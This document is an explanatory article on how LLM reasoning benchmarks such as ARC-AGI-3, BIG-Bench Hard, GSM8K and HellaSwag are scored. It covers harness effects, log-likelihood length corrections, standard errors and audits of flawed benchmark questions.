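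The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number a person takes. The designers call this measure relative human action efficiency (RHAE). For each level that the model completes,

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A level that the model does not complete scores zero. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the level score is 25%. If the model needs 100, the score is 1%. Squaring the ratio of human actions to model actions gives a low score to a model that presses buttons at random until something works. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, with later levels counting more, and the benchmark score is the average over all games.

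The details of this formula seem to have changed since launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players and that a level score could not exceed 100%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) instead uses the upper median of the human action counts and allows up to 115% for a level on which the model is faster than people. Median players need more actions than the second-best player, so the change increases the ratio and the models' scores. In the paper's April revision, Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score at release, 0.50%. In March the same model had 0.25%, and the leader had 0.37%.

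These percentages reflect both how many levels a model completes and how efficiently it completes them, so they are not accuracy scores. A score of 30% could mean either that a model matched human efficiency on levels worth 30% of the total weight and failed the rest, or that it completed every level but took about 1.8 times as many actions as people did, since (1/1.8)² is roughly 0.31. A score of 100% does not describe a typical person either, because ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public but took the median for each level only from players who completed it.

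### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same semi-private games. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. A game can last for hundreds of moves, so the model needs a way to retain what it has learned.

Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and its private reasoning disappears between requests. It is in the position of a player who forgets every thought after each move and has to rely on a notebook. The Provider Adapter harness keeps this reasoning and uses "compaction", which summarises older parts of a long record so that the model can continue to use them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each setting for how much the model reasons:

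| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting when its reasoning was preserved. When its reasoning was not preserved, scores varied by 45 points, and the model did worse at low effort than at none. The most likely explanation is that Astra could work out the rules of nearly all the games but often failed to retain what it had found. On the runs that succeeded under both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

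OpenAI had made this argument about an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's overall scores as 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. Chollet replied that developers may use general-purpose settings open to all customers if they report them clearly, but not software built for the benchmark. A test of Claude Opus 4.6 shows why he excludes such software. With a hand-made harness, the model scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

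Both of Astra's scores are informative. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and expects a truly general system to be able to keep its own notes. The adapter score is closer to what a customer would get in practice. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, mistakenly compared scores from different harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. On the same harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

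The main results so far are as follows. The December scores come from Faisal's news report and not directly from ARC Prize.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
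| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The two newest models from Google and OpenAI score 20.5 points apart on the Standard harness, but 2.5 points apart with the memory features on. Almost all of the visible difference between them therefore comes from how well they perform without those features.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected models to need more actions than people even after they could solve the games. But the run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one completed.

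It is less clear how far the improvement extends to other unfamiliar problems. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. When the researcher Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzles, it improved on its predecessor by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below the older model on one that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and that Astra's result does not make it an artificial general intelligence. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

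### BIG-Bench Hard and BIG-Bench Extra Hard

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 language tasks contributed by many researchers. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) consists of 23 of them, selected in 2022. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), BBH's makers dropped tasks that had more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human baseline, and tasks that they could not mark by multiple choice or exact match. They then dropped every task on which the best model had beaten the average human rater. This selection partly explains why models first scored low on BBH, as filtering does for the commonsense sets.

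The tasks vary a good deal. One asks for the value of a logical expression, such as

not (True and False) or False

The expression "not (True and False)" is true, because "True and False" is false and "not" reverses it. In another task, the model must keep track of objects as people swap them. Suppose Ana has a red ball, Ben a blue one and Cleo a green one. Ana and Ben swap, and then Ben and Cleo swap. Cleo now has the red ball. The rules are given in full in both tasks, so they test whether a model can carry out several steps correctly, whereas ARC-AGI mainly tests whether it can find the rule.

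Other BBH tasks are not very abstract, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, recommending a film and deciding what caused an event. The chance level also varies between tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists two options for the logical expressions task and 19 for the object-counting task, so guessing would score 50% on the first and about 5% on the second. The BBH average combines all these tasks, so it could stay the same after alignment tuning even if the model got better at judging sentences and worse at tracking swaps. The scores on individual tasks are therefore more useful.

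In 2022, models such as GPT-3 could not match the average rater on these tasks when they had to answer directly. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 the strongest models had near-perfect scores on many of them. It replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. The new logic task, for instance, replaces some of the "True" and "False" values with statements that the model has to check first, such as a claim about a country's capital. This makes the task harder, but a task that was purely formal now also requires factual knowledge.

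BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) combines the task scores with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores much more influence than an ordinary average does. For accuracies *a*₁ to *a*ₙ on *n* tasks, it is

*n* / (1/*a*₁ + 1/*a*₂ + … + 1/*a*ₙ)

BBEH combines task scores using a harmonic mean, with a small adjustment so that a zero on one task does not reduce the whole result to zero. Without this adjustment, a model with 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% and a harmonic mean of 18%. If tuning lowers the weaker score to 5%, the ordinary average falls to 47.5%, but the harmonic mean falls to about 9.5%. A large change in a BBEH score after tuning may therefore come from a small change on one task that the model was already bad at.

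At release, the best reasoning model scored 44.8% on this measure and the best model without reasoning training scored 9.8%. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) still describes the strongest reasoning models' scores as modest. ARC-AGI scores rose quickly over the same period, so that description may not hold for the newest models, and it is uncertain how much room for improvement BBEH has left.

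### Mathematics and science tests

Four other tests often appear under "reasoning" in studies of tuning.

| Benchmark | Questions | Content | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 in the test set | primary-school word problems | a number |
| MATH-500 | 500 | problems from school mathematics competitions | a number or expression |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | a difficult American competition for strong school students | a whole number from 0 to 999 |
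| GPQA Diamond | 198 | graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | one of four options |

In a typical GSM8K problem, a baker might fill six trays with 12 rolls each, sell 50 rolls and want to know how many remain. The solver has to multiply 6 by 12 and subtract 50, which leaves 22. The arithmetic is easy, but a model has to choose the right operations and carry them out in order. MATH-500 and AIME 2024 require longer solutions and methods from algebra, geometry or number theory. Scientists wrote GPQA's questions to be hard for people outside the field, even with access to the web.

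All four tests require reasoning over several steps, but they also depend on knowledge that ARC-AGI excludes. A model may fail a MATH-500 problem only because it can't recall a formula, or solve one with little reasoning because it has memorized a similar problem. Developers also use problems like these for reasoning training, so a gain may not come from preference tuning. AIME 2024 is also very small, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

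The four tests are practical for comparing models before and after tuning because mid-sized open models score well above zero on at least the easier ones. ARC-AGI is much less suitable for such models, since the Llama 2 model that Yun and colleagues tested solved almost none of its puzzles. Even on GSM8K, a drop in score like the one in the Llama 3.1 experiment could come from misreading the problems, choosing the wrong operations or making arithmetic errors. Researchers would have to read the model's written solutions to find out which.

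## How is a benchmark score computed?

The evaluator has to decide what counts as the model's answer. In log-likelihood scoring, the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the options. In generation scoring, the model writes an answer and a program compares it with the key. Both methods involve smaller choices, such as how to correct for the length of an option, which can change the same model's score by more than ten points.

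### Log-likelihood scoring step by step

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the procedure for log-likelihood scoring:

1. The evaluator appends the first option to the question, so that the two form one text.
2. The model processes this text once and returns the probability of each token given the tokens before it.
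3. The evaluator takes the logarithms of the probabilities of the option's tokens and adds them up. The question's own tokens don't count.
4. The evaluator does the same for every other option and picks the one with the highest sum.

Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the probabilities, but avoids extremely small numbers. For a question *q* and an option *a* made up of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₘ, the sum is

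S(*a*) = log P(*t*₁ | *q*) + log P(*t*₂ | *q*, *t*₁) + … + log P(*t*ₘ | *q*, *t*₁ … *t*ₘ₋₁)

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the best option is the one whose sum is closest to zero. This favours short options, since each extra token usually adds a negative number. To correct for length, evaluators can divide the sum by the number of tokens, *m*, or by the number of bytes, *b*. An ordinary English letter takes one byte, which is why many papers refer to characters instead. Evaluators can also subtract S₀(*a*), the option's sum when the model sees a neutral prompt such as "Answer:" in place of the question. The difference measures how much the question raises the option's probability.

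Suppose option A has 4 tokens and 16 bytes, and its token log-probabilities sum to −8. Option B has 10 tokens and 40 bytes, and its sum is −15. Without the question in the prompt, the sums are −14 for A and −18 for B.

| Rule | Formula | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | S(*a*) | −8 | −15 | A |
| Mean per token | S(*a*) / *m* | −8 / 4 = −2 | −15 / 10 = −1.5 | B |
| Mean per byte | S(*a*) / *b* | −8 / 16 = −0.5 | −15 / 40 = −0.375 | B |
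| Sum minus sum without the question | S(*a*) − S₀(*a*) | −8 + 14 = 6 | −15 + 18 = 3 | A |

The logarithms are natural, so the model assigns A as a whole about 1,100 times the probability of B (e⁷), but B's tokens have a higher average log-probability. The last rule selects A because A is about 400 times as probable with the question as without it (e⁶), while B is only about 20 times as probable (e³). If the correct answer is B, the model is marked right under two rules and wrong under the other two.

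### Which correction to use

The mean per token depends on how a model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the words. If another model's tokeniser cut option A into 6 tokens and the sum stayed at −8, the mean would be −1.33 and A would beat B. The mean per byte would not change. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* gives this as the reason the research group's software reports the raw sum and the mean per byte but not the mean per token. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) reply in *OLMES*, a proposed evaluation standard, that the rule only has to rank the options of one question within one model, where the tokeniser is always the same. They add that counting characters favours "yes" over "no" in yes-or-no questions because "yes" is one letter longer. Tuning normally leaves the tokeniser unchanged, so the objection to the mean per token matters little when comparing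 a model before and after tuning.

In practice the rule can matter a great deal. Gu and colleagues scored 15 base models under all four rules. Their accuracies for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Raw sum | Mean per token | Mean per character | Minus sum without the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 62.8 | 80.3 | 81.8 | 71.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 37.0 | 50.0 | 47.6 | 56.2 |
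| ARC-Challenge | 53.6 | 56.8 | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.0 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 69.9 |
| Social IQa | 54.6 | 60.1 | 62.6 | 56.4 |
| PIQA | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.6 | 67.5 |

Subtracting an option's summed log-probability without the question raises the OpenBookQA score by 19 points over the raw sum, but lowers the PIQA score by 12. Gu and colleagues attribute the gain to unexpected phrases that some benchmarks use in their options, such as "whirlpool bath" where a model would more readily produce "bathtub". The subtraction corrects for the low probability of such phrases in any context. They recommend this rule for OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, and the mean log-probability per character for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses the same rules for these six benchmarks. WinoGrande needs no correction, because the evaluator scores only the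 words after the blank, which are the same for both nouns.

These recommendations are based largely on which rule produced the highest accuracy. According to EleutherAI, GPT-3's developers likewise subtracted the sum computed without the question on a few benchmarks, and the only reason they gave was that it improved the results. A higher score doesn't prove that a rule measures reasoning better, but it makes sense to avoid a rule that hides what a model can do.

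Averaging also doesn't completely remove the effect of length. The first few tokens of a text are the hardest to predict, and later ones get easier with more context, so a long option tends to have a better average than a short one. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect on HellaSwag, where the shortest option is more than 17% shorter than the longest in half of the questions. A Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest, and 59% of the time otherwise. Length may not explain the whole gap, since the real endings differ from the machine-written ones in other ways.

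Researchers still use the method despite these flaws. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compares 23 models on 19 tests and scores the options by length-corrected log-likelihood so that very different tests can be treated alike. For tests that offer the same labels on every question, such as names of emotions, it subtracts each label's log-probability when "N/A" replaces the question, so that labels that are probable everywhere don't win too often.

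### Showing the options with letters

The evaluator can also print all the options in the prompt, each with a letter, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters. One of the AI2 ARC questions asks what Earth's core is mainly made of. The prompt lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz as A to D and ends with "Answer:". The answer is scored as correct if "B" is the most probable of the four letters. Each letter is a single token, so no correction for length is needed. The model can also compare the options, whereas in the method described above it processes each one without the others. This matters for an option such as "none of the above", which only makes sense alongside the others.

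The drawback is that the model has to be able to use the format. Gu and colleagues report these accuracies on ARC-Challenge, where chance is about 25%:

| Base model | Scoring the option's text | Scoring the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.7 billion parameters | 44.6% | 26.6% |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 49.7% | 27.2% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 54.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 57.1% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 69.0% | 93.7% |

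Falcon appears to have no knowledge of science when the evaluator scores the letters of the options, yet it gets half the questions right when the evaluator scores their text. Biderman and colleagues found an even larger gap on the Easy Set of AI2 ARC, where the base model GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% by text and 26.5% by letter. They read the model's output and saw that it was not following the format. For strong models, the text method is the misleading one. Even the largest Llama 3 scored only 69.0% with it, so the 83.62% that a much smaller Llama 3.1 model scored before the preference tuning described earlier almost certainly came from another method.

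Models can learn to answer by letter suddenly. Gu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, at intervals during pretraining. Its letter score stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, then rose above its text score. The text score had been above chance well before that, so the model already had some of the knowledge and was now learning to express it as a letter. Further training on questions and answers can have the same effect, which can bias comparisons between base and tuned models.

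Strong models generally score higher when answers are compared by letter than by text, but HellaSwag is an exception. The smaller Llama 3 scored 81.8% by text and 63.8% by letter, probably because judging how a passage continues is close to what the model did in pretraining. Gu and colleagues therefore run both versions of each test and report the higher score.

A mixed method shows the lettered options but scores the full text of each. In 2023 it caused a public dispute over MMLU, after users noticed that Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored much lower on a leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the scoring code. The model scored 63.6% with the benchmark's original code, which compared the letters, and 63.7% with code from Stanford University, which had the model generate a letter. It scored 48.8%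 with the leaderboard's code, which scored each letter together with the text after it. The choice of code also changed the order of the models. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 40-billion-parameter Falcon 58.4% to 55.8% with the original code, but lost 45.7% to 52.7% with the leaderboard's.

Comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters is more lenient than having the model generate one. If the correct answer is "B" but the most probable next token is an unrelated word, the generated answer counts as wrong, yet "B" can still be the most probable of the four letters. The choice made little difference in Hugging Face's results, where the two scores differed by at most 2.4 points for each of the eight models. Every model was given five solved examples in the prompt, which made it clear that a letter should come next.

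### Generation scoring

For open questions such as those in GSM8K, the evaluator has no list of options to compare, so the model has to write its answer. The same is true of many commercial models whose developers don't give outsiders the probabilities. Generation scoring usually goes as follows:

1. The evaluator writes a prompt with the question and often an instruction about the form of the answer, such as to put the result on the last line.
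2. The model writes its solution one token at a time. If the prompt asks for a chain of thought, or if it is a reasoning model, it works through the problem before giving the answer.
3. A program extracts the final answer from the text, usually by searching for a fixed pattern.
4. The program removes differences that don't matter, such as a currency sign, and compares the result with the key.

In the second step, the evaluator decides how to choose each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling uses a setting called the temperature to make the distribution sharper or flatter, then draws a token at random in proportion to its adjusted probability. With temperature *T*, a token of probability *p* gets a weight of *p*^(1/*T*). If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06. Because sampling is random, a model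 can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next.

Extraction can fail even when the model's answer is correct. In the baker's problem from the previous section, a model might correctly write that 22 rolls remain, then check its work by adding 50 to get 72. A program that takes the last number would extract 72 and mark the answer wrong, while one that searches for the words "the answer is" would find nothing. Biderman and colleagues warn that a pattern designed around one model's phrasing can put other models at a disadvantage, and that without the code and the written answers, nobody can tell whether a model answered incorrectly or failed to follow the format.

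If a model solves 80% of the problems and puts 90% of its answers, right and wrong alike, in a form that the program can read, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If it learns to use that form 99% of the time, its score rises to 79%, although it solves no more problems than before.

In trials by Gu and colleagues on MMLU, asking for a chain of thought raised the scores of tuned models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and slightly lowered those of base models. An evaluator who uses the same prompt for both may therefore not get the best performance from each.

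Chizhov and colleagues scored HellaSwag with both methods. For generation, they showed two models with 32 billion parameters all four endings and asked for the number of the right one. Qwen 2.5 scored about 84% by log-likelihood and 92% by generation, while OLMo 2 scored 87% and 86%, so which model ranks higher depends on the scoring method. They chose models of this size because the instruction-tuned versions were likely to answer in the required form, so tuning may explain some of Qwen's gain.

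### The effect of examples and wording

Solved examples in the prompt show a model both the task and the form of the answer. In published ARC-Challenge scores collected by Gu and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scores 49.4% in Meta's paper, with no examples in the prompt, and 59.4% on Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 25. The 7-billion-parameter version scores 45.9% and 53.1%. Both sources scored the text of each option by its average per character, so the examples are the most likely cause of the difference, although the two sets of code may have differed in other details. Most of the benefit comes from the first few examples. Gu and colleagues use five and choose them by hand, partly to avoid a set in which four of the five answers are "A".

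Gu and colleagues also tested small changes to the prompt on five models and three benchmarks. One variant used "A)" instead of "A.", added an empty line and replaced "Answer" with "Correct answer". Another replaced three of the five examples, and a third combined both sets of changes. The largest single change was a fall from 40.4% to 37.6%, for a model with 1 billion parameters on OpenBookQA. The average over the original and the three variants was never more than 1.4 points from the original score. They also cite a claim by Sclar and colleagues (2023) that formatting and the choice of examples can change accuracy on a task by as much as 80%. This is compatible with the smaller differences Gu and colleagues found, because they only tried natural prompts with carefully chosen examples. They expect larger differences with less natural prompts, such as ones that use rare symbols in place of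 letters.

With a chat model, the evaluator also has to decide whether to use its chat template. Developers train these models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's messages from the model's replies, and the template adds those markers to a prompt. Without the template, the model receives plain text in a format it rarely saw during tuning. An evaluator who uses the template must also choose whether to put the solved examples in one message or present them as earlier exchanges. Gu and colleagues studied base models and left the question of templates for later, so their reassuring results on small changes may not hold for the template. Biderman and colleagues report that people trained models on the separators a leaderboard used in order to score higher on it, which is some indirect evidence that such markers matter.

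### What evaluation harnesses standardise

An evaluation harness is software that runs many benchmarks on many models in a uniform way. One of the most popular is EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, which Biderman and colleagues develop. Each benchmark has a short configuration file that specifies:

- which data to use, and where to take the solved examples from
- the exact text of the prompt
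- whether to score the options' text, the letters or a generated answer
- how to extract a generated answer
- how to turn the results into a score
- a version number, which changes when the set-up does

The harness also handles details that are easy to get wrong. For example, many tokenisers treat "A" after a space as a different token from "A" at the start of a line, so a misplaced space can make the evaluator look up the wrong probability. Users can save each of the model's answers to check later.

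Two scores from the same harness are not comparable if the evaluators used different settings or versions. After the dispute over MMLU, volunteers rewrote the harness's code to match the original, so the same model gets different MMLU scores in older and newer versions. Scores can also differ when the benchmark and the number of examples are the same. On ARC-Challenge with 25 examples, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 60.2% on Hugging Face's leaderboard, which scored the text of the options, and 78.6% in Meta's evaluation, which scored the letters.

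OLMES is stricter than lm-eval. It prescribes the wording, the five examples and the length correction for each of ten benchmarks, which leaves evaluators little freedom to pick settings that raise their own model's score. Experts still disagree on some details. Biderman and colleagues say that the correct MMLU score counts all questions equally, while Gu and colleagues give each of its 57 subjects the same weight. For one OLMo model, the first method gives 52.8% and the second 54.4%. Either method is fine for comparing two models if the evaluator uses the same one for both.

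### The standard error of a score

Even with a fixed set-up, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. The standard error estimates how much the accuracy would vary if the test-makers had drawn a different set of questions of the same kind. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, it is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. Across repeated samples of questions, about 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the model's true accuracy.

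| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 80% | 0.4 points | 79.2–80.8% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 80% | 1.1 points | 77.8–82.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 80% | 1.8 points | 76.5–83.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 59% | 3.5 points | 52–66% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 40% | 9 points | 22–58% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. If two models each score about 59% on separate sets of 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between them has a larger one, √2 × 3.5, or about 5 points. A model normally answers the same questions before and after tuning, so a paired test, which compares the answers question by question, can often detect smaller changes.

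The lm-eval software reports a standard error by default. It can estimate one by bootstrapping, which means drawing *n* questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, recalculating the score, and doing this many times. The spread of these scores is the standard error. Bootstrapping gives nearly the same answer as the formula for plain accuracy, and it also works for scores that have no simple formula.

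Sampling adds a different kind of variation, since a model can give different answers to the same question. A model that always solves the same 12 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and never solves the rest scores 40% in every run, but it could score quite differently on 30 new problems. If a model instead has a 40% chance of solving each problem, its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 9 points, and averaging 16 runs reduces this to about 2 points. Repeated runs help only with the second model, and real models fall somewhere in between. Biderman and colleagues reproduce an analysis by Lukošiūtė of GPQA scores for OpenAI and Anthropic models, in which ten runs with confidence intervals led to very different conclusions about the models' ranking than a single run did.

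Neither kind of estimate covers the evaluator's own choices. HellaSwag's standard error is 0.4 points, but changing the length correction moved the smaller Llama 3's score on it by 19 points. For this reason, Gu and colleagues see little point in using all of HellaSwag's questions. They test models on a random 1,000, which raises the standard error to about 1.3 points.

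## Do high scores show reasoning?

A precise score can still measure something other than reasoning. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. It is low when a model can find the right answers in other ways, such as spotting badly written wrong options or remembering the questions. Researchers have found signs of both problems in the benchmarks described above, although the evidence is stronger for some tests and models than for others.

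### Flaws in HellaSwag's questions

*What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) audited all 10,042 validation questions of HellaSwag, whose wrong endings come from an early language model. Its 2026 revision, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, is the version cited earlier for the effect of option length. In the revision, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled every question and two people labelled a sample of 100. Gemini labelled 68.6% of the questions as having language errors in the wrong options, 85.1% as having implausible wrong options and 8.0% as having more than one correct option. "Implausible" here means garbled or nonsensical in itself, not just a poor fit for the passage.

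One question, labelled "roof shingle removal", describes a man sitting on a roof. In the correct ending, he starts pulling up roofing. Two of the wrong endings are easy to rule out because he wraps a pair of skis in one and holds a Rubik's cube in the other. In the third, he "is ripping level tiles off", which describes almost the same activity in odd English. A model that rejects this ending may be reacting to the wording rather than the situation.

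Flaws in the wrong options can give the answer away, because the correct endings have fewer of them. The audit's results fit this. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 62% overall, 64% on questions with an implausible wrong option, and 38% on the few questions whose correct ending was incoherent. Since 85.1% of the questions have an implausible option, the model must have got only about half of the remaining questions right. Those questions may also be harder for other reasons.

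The percentages are less certain than they look. In the 2025 version, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the labelling, with differently worded instructions. It found nonsensical wrong options in 84.5% of the questions, close to Gemini's figure, but ungrammatical ones in only 39.4%, and several equally good answers in 21.1%. The human sample doesn't resolve the uncertainty, because the two people agreed about language errors in the wrong options on 73% of the questions, but about implausible options on only 40%. They hardly ever named the same alternative correct answers, a category that Chizhov and colleagues call largely subjective and leave out of their further analysis. We can safely conclude that HellaSwag contains many language errors, but the 8.0% figure rests almost entirely on one model's labels.

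### Answering without the question

A more direct test is to hide the passage, as HellaSwag's creators had done with SWAG, and see whether the model's choice changes. Chizhov and colleagues removed the activity label and the passage and kept only the endings, with any opening words they had. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. When they replaced the passage with filler text ("Lorem ipsum dolor..."), about 65% stayed the same.

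The table shows three of the models. The scores without the passage are sums of the audit's rounded figures.

| Model and scoring method | With the passage | Without the passage | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, log-likelihood | 62% | 47% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, log-likelihood | 84% | 62% | 71% |
| OLMo 2 32B, log-likelihood | 87% | 65% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, generation | 92% | 70% | 70% |
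| OLMo 2 32B, generation | 86% | 50% | 50% |

On about 18% of HellaSwag questions, all ten models tested by log-likelihood or generation chose the correct ending without seeing the passage. A blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so ten models guessing independently would all be right on only about one question in a million. The endings alone therefore reveal a good deal about the answer. A correct answer to such a question is poor evidence that a model has connected a situation with its likely outcome, which is what HellaSwag is supposed to test.

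A model can use the passage and still make the same choice it would have made without it, so the 68% is not the share of questions on which the models ignored the passage. For example, a model that answers every question correctly with the passage and 60% correctly without it makes the same choice on 60% of the questions, even if it used the passage every time. The passage also clearly helps. Adding it changed Llama's choice from wrong to right on 19% of the questions and from right to wrong on 4%. Without the passage, OLMo 2 scored 15 points lower by generation than by log-likelihood, so how well a model can do from the endings alone also depends on the scoring method.

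Similar problems affect other benchmarks to varying degrees. Chizhov and colleagues tested the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and found that language errors in PIQA's wrong options also made the questions easier. WinoGrande's options, which are just two nouns, had no such errors, but errors in its sentences made the task harder. They also cite a study that found serious errors in at least 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

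### Do repaired benchmarks work better?

The first audit produced GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of HellaSwag. Chizhov and colleagues removed questions with faulty language, doubtful answers or large differences in option length. They then removed those that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the passage. This left 1,525 questions, 15% of the original set. Small models scored below chance on them without the passage, partly because the last filter had removed questions that these same models had answered correctly.

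*WinoWhat* rewords WinoGrande's validation sentences so that a model can't rely on the original wording, and it keeps both the easy and the hard ones. It also labels each question with the kind of everyday knowledge it requires, such as knowledge about time, so evaluators can score each kind separately.

A cleaner test is not necessarily more useful. Gevers and Daelemans asked in August 2026 whether commonsense scores predict how well models do on other tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge. They tested 23 models on four standard benchmarks, a revised version of each, and eight other tasks. For each pair of tests, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the models. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models without ties, it is

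ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A value of 1 means that the tests rank the models identically, 0 means that the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. These are the average correlations with accuracy on the eight tasks:

| Benchmark | Revision | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | paraphrased | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| WinoGrande | paraphrased (WinoWhat) | 0.34 | 0.25 |
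| HellaSwag | filtered (GoldenSwag) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Social IQa | filtered | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Apart from WinoWhat, the revisions mostly kept the models in the same order as the originals, and none of them reliably predicted scores on the other tasks better than the originals did. WinoWhat changed the order but predicted those scores less well. WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 with False Beliefs, a test of whether a model can follow what a mistaken person thinks, while WinoWhat had a correlation of 0.35. Gevers and Daelemans helped to create WinoWhat, so they had no obvious reason to favour this result.

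Even the original benchmarks were a poor guide to choosing a model. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on one of the eight tasks by about six places on average. With 23 models, a random ranking would differ by 7.7 places on average, so the benchmarks did only a little better than chance overall. They predicted some tasks well, mainly False Beliefs and TRIP, which requires a model to track the physical state of objects through a short story. They were little help in predicting others, such as understanding indirect requests. A benchmark's topic also made little difference, since Social IQa was not reliably better than the other benchmarks at predicting the social tasks.

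A correlation with False Beliefs may exist only because generally better models do better on both tests. Gevers and Daelemans therefore adjusted for each model's size, its family (such as Llama or Qwen) and its scores on three tests of grammar, science and formal subjects. After this adjustment and a correction for the number of comparisons, no commonsense benchmark had a statistically significant correlation with any of the tasks.

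This doesn't prove that the benchmarks measure nothing beyond general ability. The study had only 23 models from six families, and some correlations remained large after the adjustment, especially between HellaSwag and TRIP. Even before the correction for multiple comparisons, a correlation needed to be roughly 0.5 to be significant. Gevers and Daelemans acknowledge that their statistical power, the chance of detecting a real relationship, was limited. Some tasks were also very short, including one with just 31 questions, which makes their scores noisy and tends to weaken correlations.

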